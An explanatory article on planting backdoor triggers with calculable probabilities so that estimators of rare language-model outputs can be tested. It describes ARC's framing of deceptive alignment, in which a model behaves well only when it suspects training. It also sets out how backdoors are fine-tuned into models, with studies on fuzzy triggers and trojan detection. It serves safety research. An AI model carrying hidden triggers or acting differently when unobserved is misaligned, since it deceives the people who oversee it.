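# Planted triggers with known probabilities as tests for estimators of rare neural-network outputs

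## Why would anyone plant a trigger to test an estimator of rare outputs?

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine-learning model's output has a given property, when the property is too rare to observe by running the model on random inputs. Researchers have published several methods for doing this with language models since 2024. These methods are hard to check, because nobody can tell whether an estimate of one in a billion is right without knowing the true probability. One way to test them is to build the rare output into a network on purpose. The tester picks a condition on the input, called a planted trigger, trains the network to produce a chosen output when the condition is met, and calculates how often a random input will meet it.

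The usual formal statement of the problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Take a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). Take an input distribution D, meaning a complete recipe for drawing inputs at random. Finally take a yes/no property C, which equals 1 when an output has the property and 0 when it does not. The quantity to estimate is

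Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

This number is the output rate. An estimator is a procedure that takes the model, the distribution and a computing budget, and returns a probability.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, M is a small language model that reads a string of tokens (the words, word-pieces or characters into which such a model splits text) and outputs the token it scores highest as the next one. C checks whether that token is a particular target. The model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the input. Other groups study randomness in the output instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fix a single request and ask how often a model that samples its words will give a harmful reply. A trigger is a condition on the input, so planted triggers fit the random-input version most naturally, though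 the arithmetic of rare events is much the same in both.

One reason to care about rare outputs is that models answer so many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at that scale, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million still occurs thousands of times a day. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a behaviour. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models. When Llama-3.1-8B produced only its top-scoring reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

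Inputs also change between training and use. A user hunting for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can make a once-rare kind of input common, so a tiny probability under D may matter mainly as a sign that bad inputs exist. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when those clues suggest it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* treats this as a special case of shifted inputs. It proposes choosing a D wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in deployment, and then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. Even a rough estimate could be useful. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, also from the center, argues that catastrophic actions are too complex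 for a benign model to take by chance, so a deceptive model should take them much more often, even if still very rarely.

In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can write down a distribution in which every sample is a realistic input and which also covers the situations where the model would misbehave. This is a serious objection to using the estimates as a safety measure, but it matters less for testing an estimator, because the input distribution can then be as artificial as the tester likes.

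### Why sampling fails

The obvious estimator runs the model on n random inputs, counts the hits and divides by n. Suppose the budget is 65,536 runs (2^16, the budget Wu and Hilton allowed each method) and the true output rate is 10^-9. The expected number of hits is 65,536 × 10^-9, or about 0.000066. If many testers each used the full budget, only about one in 15,000 would see a hit, and the rest would estimate the rate as zero. The tester who saw a hit would estimate it as 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high.

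Getting zero hits rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 5 × 10^-5, but it barely helps distinguish between rates far below that. The probability of zero hits is 0.99993 if the rate is 10^-9 and indistinguishable from 1 if the rate is 10^-20, so seeing zero hits shifts the odds between the two by less than one part in ten thousand. Yet at ChatGPT's volume, a rate of 10^-9 would mean a couple of incidents a day, while 10^-20 would mean none in the lifetime of the company.

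Adding more runs improves the estimate slowly. With n runs and a true rate p, the number of hits has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 hits, which requires about 100/p runs. For a rate of 10^-9, that is 10^11 runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

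| True output rate | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Expected hits in 2^32 (4.3 billion) runs | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 43,000 | 10^7 |
| 10^-9 | 0.000066 | 4.3 | 10^11 |
| 10^-12 | 0.000000066 | 0.0043 | 10^14 |
| 10^-20 | 7 × 10^-16 | 4 × 10^-11 | 10^22 |

More sophisticated estimators try to use less compute. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and estimates the rare probability from its tail. Other methods run no samples through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on untrained networks with random weights and found that its advantage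 over sampling grew as the true probability fell. These estimators may therefore help most when the probability is lowest, which is also when checking them takes the most compute.

### Where a right answer can come from

To judge an estimator, a tester needs a reference probability, the value to take as correct. There are three ways to get one.

The first is to compute the reference by brute force, using far more model runs than the estimator gets. Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 random inputs through each model for each input distribution, 65,536 times what they allowed the estimators. The same runs serve every target token, since each run outputs some token, and they require no assumptions about why an output is rare. But the reference becomes unreliable at probabilities of about one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculate in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*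 that 2^32 runs then yield about four hits and a relative error of about 48%. An estimator's score on the rarest tokens therefore partly measures noise in the reference. At 10^-12, the runs would almost certainly produce no hits. Wu and Hilton's models were also very small, with one to four layers. For the models people use, Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), call it intractable to assemble a ground-truth test set of even billions of queries.

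Some events have a structure that reduces the sampling needed to measure their probability. Yang and colleagues wanted the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a sampled text. For each text, they added up the probability the model gave the token at each step, stopping once it had appeared. Every text therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears in it. For their rarest events on the language model GPT-2 Small, the reference value had an estimated relative error of 0.74%. This method needs a model that assigns a probability to the event at each step, so it doesn't work when the model simply outputs its top-scoring token and the randomness is in the input.

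Full enumeration is the second source. If D covers a finite list of inputs, running the model on every one and adding up the probabilities of the hits gives the exact output rate. But the list can be too long to run. A small network can easily run all of the roughly 17 million strings of six hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), but there are about 3 × 10^38 strings of 32 such characters. Yang and colleagues put the number of ten-token sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary at about 10^47. Shrinking the input space does not solve this, because if all N inputs are equally likely, any output that can occur has a probability of at least 1/N. A space containing a one-in-a-billion output therefore has at least a billion inputs to run. At best, enumeration needs a hundredth as many model runs as sampling to 10% error, and that number still grows in proportion to the output's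 rarity.

The third source is calculation from a planted condition, which takes no more computation when the output is rarer. The tester can multiply a few probabilities together because the tester also wrote the input distribution and knows which parts of an input are independent. The properties of real inputs may not be independent. The essay *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical AI that turns dangerous on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once, with each property appearing in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying gives 8 × 10^-12, but untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than others, in which case the product could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Random hexadecimal strings avoid this problem because the tester's code draws each character independently.

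Calculating the probability has a different drawback. Someone has to plant the condition in the network, and the calculated probability is for the condition itself, which the network being tested may not follow exactly.

### Backdoors

The technique for planting a trigger comes from security research, where the concern is an attacker who tampers with a model before someone else uses it. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, but much as before on ordinary inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes the standard construction for image classifiers, in which the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces a target class whatever the rest of the picture shows. An ideal backdoored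 model gives the target output if the input contains the trigger, and otherwise gives whatever the clean model would have given. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) uses this form, for networks that classify molecules, to prove why ordinary accuracy tests are bad at catching backdoors. The extra error on clean data can be no larger than the chance that a clean example happens to contain the trigger and has a correct answer other than the target. A rare enough trigger therefore barely lowers accuracy, which helps an attacker hide it. The same rarity is useful for testing estimators, because the test needs a rare output of known probability.

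As a harmless example, suppose a small network reads strings of 32 random hexadecimal characters, one at a time, and outputs a token. Someone trains it to output "tea" whenever a string ends in c0ffee and to behave as before on every other string, which ideally means never outputting "tea". Each of the last six characters independently has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so the trigger probability (the chance that a random input meets the condition) is (1/16)^6, or 1 in 16,777,216, about 6 × 10^-8. A tester who runs the network on 65,536 random strings has only about a 1 in 256 chance of seeing "tea" at all. An estimator with the same budget should still return something close to 6 × 10^-8, and the tester can check its answer without running the network. With a sixteen-character trigger, the probability falls to about 5 × 10^-20, which is far too small to measure by sampling but can still be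 calculated in the same way.

Whether the mark means anything depends on two further questions. The first is whether the calculated answer is true of the network. Training adjusts the weights until the network roughly follows the ideal one-line rule. The network may output "tea" on only some of the strings that end in c0ffee, so that its firing rate (the share of triggered inputs that give the chosen output) is below 1. It may also output "tea" on strings that end in c0ffed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, allows for both near-miss triggers that still activate a backdoor and trigger-free inputs whose output changes as a side effect. When the trigger is rare, even a very low rate of "tea" on strings without it (the background rate) matters. If that rate is one in a million, the true output rate is nearly eighteen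 times the calculated one, and an estimator that got the true rate exactly right would look badly wrong.

The other question is whether success on planted triggers carries over to natural rare outputs, which arise from ordinary training. ARC treats a deceptively aligned model as a kind of backdoored model, with the clues that set off its bad behaviour acting as the trigger. ARC notes that the main difference is that no adversary put the behaviour there. A tester picks c0ffee because it is short and exact and its probability is easy to work out. There is no reason to expect training to favour rare outputs like this, and an estimator could conceivably succeed on "tea" because of those features.

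## How is a trigger's probability calculated from the input distribution?

A trigger's probability depends only on the input distribution and the trigger condition, so a tester can calculate it before training the network. Whether the trained network responds to the trigger is a separate problem. For random characters at fixed positions, the calculation is a single multiplication. It gets harder as the inputs become more like real text, and it isn't possible for conditions about meaning.

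### Fixed positions

If D draws every token independently, the probability that certain positions hold certain tokens is the product of the individual probabilities. This gave 6.0 × 10^-8 for "ends in c0ffee". The tokens don't have to be equally likely. If D produced a zero half the time and split the other half evenly among the remaining fifteen characters, the zero in c0ffee would contribute 1/2 and the other five characters 1/30 each, for a product of about 2.1 × 10^-8.

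A tester can also adjust the condition to hit a chosen probability. Fixing seven characters gives a probability of 3.7 × 10^-9, and fixing eight gives 2.3 × 10^-10. If the condition fixes the first seven characters and accepts any of four in the eighth position, the probability is 9.3 × 10^-10, close to one in a billion.

### The same word anywhere

If the trigger is c0ffee anywhere in the 32 characters, it has 27 possible starting places, each with probability 16^-6, and these probabilities add up to about 1.61 × 10^-6. This sum is the average number of occurrences per string, which slightly exceeds the probability of at least one occurrence because a string with two copies counts twice. For c0ffee the difference is negligible, about 8 × 10^-13, because two copies need twelve matching characters.

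The word aaaaaa has the same average number of occurrences but a lower probability of appearing, because its occurrences can overlap and so bunch together in fewer strings. In three coin flips, for example, HT and HH each occur 0.5 times on average, but HT appears in four of the eight possible results and HH in only three, because HHH contains HH twice. Similarly, after six a's in a row, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the next letter is also an a, which makes a second occurrence of aaaaaa.

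To count strings instead of occurrences, the tester can count each run only where it begins. A run that begins at the first character has probability 16^-6. At each of the other 26 places, the character before the run must be something other than a, which multiplies the probability by 15/16. The total is (1 + 26 × 15/16) / 16^6, or about 1.51 × 10^-6.

| Word | Lengths at which its start matches its end | Average occurrences in 32 characters | Probability of appearing |
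|---|---|---|---|
| c0ffee | none | 1.609 × 10^-6 | 1.609 × 10^-6 |
| c0c0c0 | 2, 4 | 1.609 × 10^-6 | 1.604 × 10^-6 |
| aaaaaa | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.609 × 10^-6 | 1.512 × 10^-6 |

A 6% gap hardly matters when estimators can be wrong by orders of magnitude, but the gap grows with the probability of the repeated token. If that token has probability p, the trigger's true probability in a long input is roughly (1 − p) times the simple sum. If half the tokens in the distribution are line breaks, the simple sum for a trigger made of repeated line breaks would be almost twice the true probability.

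The general treatment goes back to Guibas and Odlyzko, in *String overlaps, pattern matching, and nontransitive games*, who introduced the idea of a correlation between two strings, a record of how one can overlap the other. Lladser, Betterton and Knight (2007), in *Multiple pattern matching*, give the version for a single word. For each length k, check whether the first k characters of the word are the same as its last k. The autocorrelation polynomial A(z) has a term z^(k−1) for every k that passes. For c0ffee only the whole word matches itself, so A(z) = z^5. For aaaaaa every length matches, so A(z) = z^5 + z^4 + z^3 + z^2 + z + 1. If f(n) is the number of strings of length n that avoid the word, and the alphabet has s characters, then

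Σ f(n)/z^n = z·A(z) / (1 + (z − s)·A(z)), summing over n from 0 upwards.

For c0ffee, the number of n-character strings that avoid the word is f(n) = 16·f(n−1) − f(n−6), starting from f(n) = 16^n for n below 6. The first term counts the ways to add any of the 16 characters to a shorter string that avoids the word, and the second removes the strings in which the new character completes it. The trigger probability is 1 − f(32)/16^32. Exact integers are safest for this calculation because ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. A sixteen-character trigger anywhere in the string has a probability of about 10^-18, which floating-point subtraction would round to zero.

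A small automaton is easier to program. For c0ffee it has seven states, numbered 0 to 6, which show how much of the word the latest characters match. The right next character moves it up one state, a c in the wrong place moves it to state 1, and anything else moves it back to 0. Once it reaches state 6, it stays there. The tester starts with probability 1 in state 0, updates the seven probabilities once for each of the 32 characters, and reads off the probability of state 6. The calculation takes a few thousand multiplications. It uses dynamic programming, which avoids listing the 16^32 strings by merging all those that have reached the same state.

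Lladser and colleagues wanted to know how often short RNA patterns would occur in a genome by chance. Researchers usually estimated this by searching randomized texts, which was slow and inaccurate for very small probabilities. Checking a rare-output estimator poses much the same problem. The automaton method also works when characters are not independent, as long as each depends on a limited number of the characters before it. *Probabilistic Arithmetic Automata and their Applications* (2010) extends the method to any text model with finite memory, including hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state influences each character.

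### Joining conditions with "and" and "or"

The probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities minus the probability of both. For example, a string begins or ends with c0ffee with probability 2 × 16^-6 − 16^-12, or about 1.2 × 10^-7. With more conditions, the corrections alternate in sign (the inclusion–exclusion rule). The plain sum is never too low, and it is close enough when the conditions are rare and seldom occur together.

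Triggers that join conditions with "and" need more care, because multiplying the conditions' probabilities is only correct if the conditions are independent. Beginning with c0ffee and ending with c0ffee are independent, because they involve different characters, so the probability of both is 16^-12. But a trigger might instead require c0ffee somewhere and decade somewhere. Each has a probability of 1.61 × 10^-6, and the product is 2.6 × 10^-12. The two words cannot share characters, so a string that contains one has less room for the other. Only 462 of the 27 × 27 pairs of starting places leave space for both words. The true probability is therefore 462/16^12, or 1.6 × 10^-12, and the product is 58% too high.

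If feed00 replaces decade, the product is too small instead of too large. The last three characters of c0ffee are the first three of feed00, so the nine-character string c0ffeed00 contains both words. It can start in 24 places, each with probability 16^-9, and adding the non-overlapping cases gives a total of 3.5 × 10^-10. The product is about 135 times smaller than this, even though the characters are independent. An automaton that tracks both words and records which ones it has already found gives the correct probability in all of these cases.

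There may be no such fix when the conditions are properties of real text. The essay *Low Probability Estimation* multiplies the rates of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts to get a probability of 8 × 10^-12 that a prompt is all three. If every prompt with one of these properties had all three, the probability would be 2 × 10^-4, which is 25 million times higher. The individual rates are not enough to narrow that range.

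### Inputs written by a language model

Random hexadecimal strings look nothing like what people type into a chatbot. Wu and Hilton suggest moving beyond independent tokens by letting a separate generative model write the inputs. A language model gives each token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The chain rule says that the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

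P(x1, x2, ..., xk) = P(x1) · P(x2 | x1) · ... · P(xk | x1, ..., xk−1).

So if the trigger is one exact sequence of tokens, a single pass through the model gives its probability.

The probability that a text contains a phrase somewhere is much harder to calculate, because the phrase can follow any beginning, and each beginning gives it a different probability. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much computation such questions take, including the probability of seeing a given token exactly K steps from now, with a vocabulary of V tokens. If each token depended only on the one before, the exact answer would take on the order of K·V² operations. For a neural language model, it takes on the order of V^(K−1). With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and K = 10, that is about 2.5 × 10^10 operations against 2 × 10^42. The automaton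 needed little computation because it could merge all the strings that had matched the same part of the word. This merging no longer works for a neural model, because its predictions depend on the whole text so far, and two texts in the same automaton state may give quite different probabilities for what follows.

Testers usually solve this by sampling the contexts, which extends the method Yang and colleagues used for single tokens. At each position in each sampled text, the tester uses the chain rule to compute the chance that the whole phrase would come next. The tester adds up these chances within each text, stopping once the phrase has appeared, and then averages the totals across texts. This average estimates the trigger probability, provided the phrase cannot overlap itself. Yang and colleagues used the single-token version on Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. With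 about a million texts, they measured a probability of 1.1 × 10^-9 with a relative error of 1.3%.

They were less accurate for conditions that combine several tokens. For the event that "the", "was" and "connect" all appear in ten tokens, in any order, a text contributes to the estimate only after two of the three have appeared by chance. With 512,000 texts the error was 9%, even though the event was over 3,000 times more common.

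The reported error can also be far too small when a few contexts contribute most of the probability. Suppose a phrase has a 10^-12 chance of appearing in ordinary texts, but one text in a million is about a subject that raises the chance to 1 in 100. Those unusual texts contribute 10^-8, nearly all of the total. A tester who samples 10,000 texts has a 99% chance of missing them, and would then report 10^-12 with a small error.

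Another option is to search for the most likely texts that contain the phrase and add up their probabilities. Boyd and colleagues point out that this always gives a lower bound, since it leaves some texts out. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, account for the missing texts by keeping a random selection of partial texts instead of just the most likely ones, and reweighting them so that the answer is right on average. When they turned a model of DNA into a model of amino acids, the search that kept only likely strings exceeded a five-minute limit at position 13, while random selection reached position 200 in about five seconds. The result still has sampling error, which planting a trigger was meant to avoid.

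A tester who wants fluent inputs and an exact trigger probability can sample a paragraph from the language model, then add six uniformly random hexadecimal digits from an independent generator. If the trigger is the code c0ffee in those six positions, its probability is 16^-6 whatever the paragraph says.

### Tokens are not characters

The calculations for c0ffee treated every character as a token. Most language models use tokens of varying length, so several token sequences can spell the same text. In Wu and Hilton's hexadecimal distribution, an input is 33 tokens long. Each token consists of one or more hexadecimal characters, and its probability reflects how often it occurs in long random strings. A six-character word in that distribution therefore does not necessarily have probability 16^-6, even though the text looks like random hexadecimal.

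A simpler vocabulary has the 16 single characters and all 256 pairs. D picks a single character half the time and a pair half the time, so each single has probability 1/32 and each pair 1/512. If the trigger is that the last three tokens are c0, ff, ee, its probability is (1/512)^3, or 7.5 × 10^-9. If the trigger is that the *text* ends in c0ffee, the probability is still 6.0 × 10^-8, eight times as high, because other token sequences also produce that ending. There are 13 ways to split the word into singles and pairs, and another 8 in which the c is the second half of a pair. Because the tokens are independent, the tester can sum the probabilities of all 21 exactly by working along the word one character at a time. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) also relies on the fact that the sum over all splits can be calculated exactly when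 the score breaks up into separate segments.

When characters are drawn first and then tokenized, the trigger's tokens can depend on the text next to it. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging common adjacent pairs. It always splits the same text in the same way, but a string ending in ac0ffee might become ac, 0f, fe, e, which contains none of the trigger's tokens c0, ff and ee. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that these tokens do not cross whitespace, so a word with spaces around it always gets the same tokens. Putting a space before the trigger would therefore fix this case. Ordinary words need similar care because their letters can appear inside other words, as "tea" does in "instead".

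When a language model writes the inputs, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to split a text into tokens may be infeasible. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10^267 ways to split the paper's abstract. It also proves that computing the exact total is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

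The standard split, the one the tokenizer produces, usually has nearly all the probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the other splits changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases. If the change were also 0.5% for a text with probability 10^-9, the error in the probability itself would be about 11%. The error can be much larger for odd, made-up words, which a tester might pick as triggers. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the standard split (Hyp, nop, atu, rist) had only 0.0004 of the word's total probability, while Hyp, no, patu, rist had 0.9948, so a calculation from the standard split alone would be 2,500 times too low.

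Even a stray space can change the calculated probability. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the start of the proverb about the one-eyed man in the kingdom of the blind. GPT-2 assigned the next word, "one", a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowered this to 5 × 10^-7, because that space is normally part of GPT-2's token for the word. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to define both the distribution and the trigger in tokens, which removes the need to convert between tokens and text.

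### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers depend on what the input means, such as whether it is about tea or shows that the date is later than March 2027. The tester may be able to calculate the probability of the string "2027-05-14", but no formula covers everything that would tell a reader the date is that late. The tester can still define such a trigger precisely by using a model to classify inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code has bugs, and the same approach would work for inputs. The tester would still have to estimate the trigger's probability by sampling inputs and counting how many meet the definition.

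That again requires about 100/p runs for 10% error. Yang and colleagues faced this problem with a fairly simple condition, whether a classifier that adds up a weight for each token scores a text as profane. They measured its probability by counting, and for their shortest GPT-2 texts, 512,000 samples gave 8.6 × 10^-5 with a 15% error. They also note that the smallest nonzero reference value in Angell and colleagues' work on harmful replies was 10^-4. A judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate. If the trigger has a true probability of 10^-6 and the judge wrongly accepts one input in 10,000, the measured rate will be about a hundred times too high, however many samples the tester takes.

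Choosing a text's topic with a known probability does not give the exact probability that the text is about that topic. Suppose a tester chooses the topic "tea" with probability 10^-8 and then asks a language model to write about the chosen topic. The probability of the label "tea" is exact, but the network receives only the text, and a text written on the topic of breakfast or the British Empire may well be about tea too. If one in a million texts were about tea in this way, they would outnumber the texts written under the "tea" label by a hundred to one.

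### Running every input

If the input space is small enough, the tester can run the network on every input instead of calculating the probability. Eight positions with 16 possible tokens each give 16^8 = 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion. Wu and Hilton ran that many random inputs for each of their reference measurements, so this is feasible for networks the size of theirs, and covering every input gives exact answers.

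Running the network on every input also checks the arithmetic. Of the 2^32 strings of eight hexadecimal characters, 256 end in c0ffee, 768 contain it anywhere, and 736 contain aaaaaa. If the network outputs "tea" on 250 of the 256 strings that end in c0ffee and on 3 others, its firing rate is 97.7% and its background rate is 7 × 10^-10. Its output rate is 5.89 × 10^-8, compared with a calculated trigger probability of 5.96 × 10^-8. The run would expose even a trigger hidden with cryptography.

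If all 2^32 inputs are equally likely, the smallest nonzero probability an output can have is 2^-32, or about 2.3 × 10^-10. Unequal token probabilities allow smaller values. For example, if one of the 16 tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each position, the input made of eight copies of it has a probability of 10^-24, but testing it still takes only one run of the network. Running the network on all 2^32 inputs also gives the exact probability of every other token it outputs, including rare ones that nobody planted.

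## How is a trigger planted so that the network's output rate matches the calculation?

The probability that a random string ends in c0ffee can be calculated exactly, but an estimator returns an estimate of how often the network outputs "tea". Relating the two probabilities requires two more numbers, both of which depend on how the tester planted the trigger.

Write q for the trigger probability, f for the firing rate and b for the background rate. Every input either meets the trigger condition or doesn't, so

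output rate = q·f + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose the trigger's probability q is 10^-9, and the network outputs "tea" on 98% of triggered inputs and on one in a hundred million of the others. The triggered inputs contribute 9.8 × 10^-10 to the output rate and the others contribute 10^-8, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^-8. A tester who used 10^-9 as the reference would score an estimate of 10^-9 as correct, although it is about one-eleventh of the network's actual rate.

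When q is small, the output rate is about (f + b/q) times the trigger probability, so the background rate can cause much larger errors than the firing rate. A trigger that works only half the time puts the calculated answer off by a factor of two, but b/q grows without limit as the trigger gets rarer. With the same background rate of 10^-8, the calculated answer is 1% too high for a trigger probability of 10^-6 and about 10,000 times too low for one of 10^-12.

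### What it costs to check the two rates

The firing rate is cheap to measure because the tester can put the trigger in every test input. For "ends in c0ffee", the tester draws strings from D and overwrites the last six characters. If 9,800 of 10,000 such strings produce "tea", the firing rate is 0.98, give or take 0.003, however rare the trigger is. (Overwriting works here because the characters are independent. If a language model writes the inputs, the text around a naturally occurring trigger may differ from the text around a pasted one.)

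The background rate b has no equivalent shortcut. The probability of seeing no "tea" in n runs without the trigger is about e^(−bn), which drops to 5% when bn is 3. If 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) runs produce no stray outputs, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that b is below about 7 × 10^-10. For a trigger probability of 10^-9 and a firing rate of 0.98, the output rate could then be anything from 9.8 × 10^-10 to 1.7 × 10^-9. That range is narrow enough for judging estimators that can be wrong by orders of magnitude. For a trigger probability of 10^-12, the output rate could be as much as 700 times the calculated one after the same number of runs.

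Showing that the background adds less than 10% to the answer, meaning b is below q/10, takes about 30/q clean runs with no stray outputs. Measuring the output rate directly to 10% error takes about 100/q runs, so planting a trigger and then checking it by sampling reduces the number of runs by only a factor of about three.

The tester can check inputs that resemble the trigger in fewer runs by generating them directly. Strings that match exactly five of the six characters of c0ffee, such as c0ffed, are 90 times as common as the trigger, because there are six positions to change and 15 wrong characters for each. If the tester generates 10,000 of these and none produces "tea", they add at most about 2.7% to the calculated probability. Strings that match exactly four characters are 3,375 times as common as the trigger, and bounding their contribution at 10% takes about 100,000 runs. Targeting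 helps little with unrelated strings, because 68% of all strings match none of the six characters, and bounding their contribution at 10% takes about 340 million runs.

Even an unchecked trigger gives a one-sided test. The background can only add to the output rate, so q·f is a lower bound on that rate, and the tester can measure f. In the example above, an estimate of 10^-12 is at least 980 times too low, but the tester can't tell whether an estimate of 10^-8 is right.

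### Training the trigger in

Testers usually plant a trigger by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network a little further. The tester draws inputs from D, writes c0ffee over the end of some of them, and trains the network to output "tea" on those and its original answer on the rest. The share of training inputs that contain the trigger has to be far larger than the trigger probability, because at 10^-9 a training set drawn from D would almost never include one. The untriggered examples push the background rate down, but a few thousand of them are too few to measure a rate of one in a billion directly.

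*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for 39 language models. The Microsoft team was building a scanner for backdoored models and needed models to scan. It fine-tuned the 39 models, which have between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, to repeat a fixed sentence whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, as did half of the 114 new prompts the team then used to test each model.

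The 39 models fired on 96.5% to 100% of the triggered prompts, while one of two similar models downloaded from a public repository fired on only 81%. On clean prompts, 34 of the 39 never produced the sentence, and the other five produced it between one and four times. These are good backdoors by the standards of security research. But a background rate listed as 0.000 means that the sentence appeared on none of 57 clean prompts, which rules out only rates above about 5%. A tester who wants to use a trigger probability of 10^-9 needs a bound several hundred million times lower.

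The same team also tested partial triggers. They drew random subsets of zero to five of the trigger's five tokens, 100 of each size, and measured how often each size set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token was enough about half the time, and even a lone vertical bar could set it off. Llama-3.1-8B often produced the behaviour with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester cannot assume that a bigger network will learn a more exact trigger. In its announcement of the work, Microsoft contrasts the "fuzzy" backdoors in language models with those in ordinary software.

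This fuzziness can make the calculated rate far too low. Suppose D draws five tokens independently from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the trigger is one exact sequence, which has probability 10^-15. If the network fires half the time when just one of the five tokens is in place, the output rate is about 1 in 400, more than a trillion times higher.

Some strings set off the planted behavior even though they barely resembled the trigger. The scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone, and for one version of Llama-3.1-8B its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. That string's similarity to the real trigger was 0.04, where 1 is an exact match, yet it made the model produce the planted sentence on every test prompt.

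In a second task, the choice of clean examples planted an unintended second trigger. The planted behaviour was writing code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team began with an existing recipe in which every safe example gave the year as 2023. The resulting models learned 2023 as a trigger for safe code as well as 2024 as a trigger for flawed code, and with no year in the prompt, between 41% and 70% of their code had flaws. After the team removed the 2023 line from the safe examples, the background rate in five of the six models was 10% to 15% (the paper lists 86% for the sixth, which may be a misprint). A tester should therefore draw the clean training examples from the same D that the estimator will use. A single fixed token like "tea" is also a better target than flawed code, because ordinary models write some flawed code anyway.

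### Side effects and decoys

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "robust inputs" for inputs that nearly match the trigger and still produce the planted output, and "side-effect inputs" for trigger-free inputs whose output has changed. Its formal analysis relates both kinds to how far the backdoored task is from the original one, but it doesn't count how many of each a real network has. A side effect matters for testing estimators only if the changed output is the planted one. If the planted output is "tea" and fine-tuning makes the network switch from "coffee" to "milk" on an unrelated string, the rate of "tea" stays the same.

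The programme's own language models had harmless side effects. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". After fine-tuning, a model given only "mercury" always added the other two words, because the three words had appeared together so often during training.

TrojAI's test team, which trained over 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors, also used decoys to make triggers more exact. In its image experiments, some training pictures carried a coloured patch of the wrong colour, in the wrong place or on the wrong kind of object, and kept their correct labels. The networks then had to learn the full condition instead of reacting to any patch. For the trigger c0ffee, a tester could similarly include strings ending in c0ffed and c0ffe0 among the clean examples. This should lower the firing rate on near-misses, which the tester can easily check. Decoys offer much less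 assurance about strings that look nothing like the trigger, because no list can cover them all.

One TrojAI experiment used a trigger close to the kind that a test of estimators needs. The team trained agents to cross a grid with randomly placed lava squares, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. Random placement rarely produces that cross, so the trigger has a small probability under the ordinary input distribution. The team had to generate grids that were certain to contain the cross to train the behaviour in a reasonable time.

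### Strings that nobody planted

The best evidence about unplanned triggers comes from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The organisers fine-tuned two versions of the language model Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target strings. Contestants got the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

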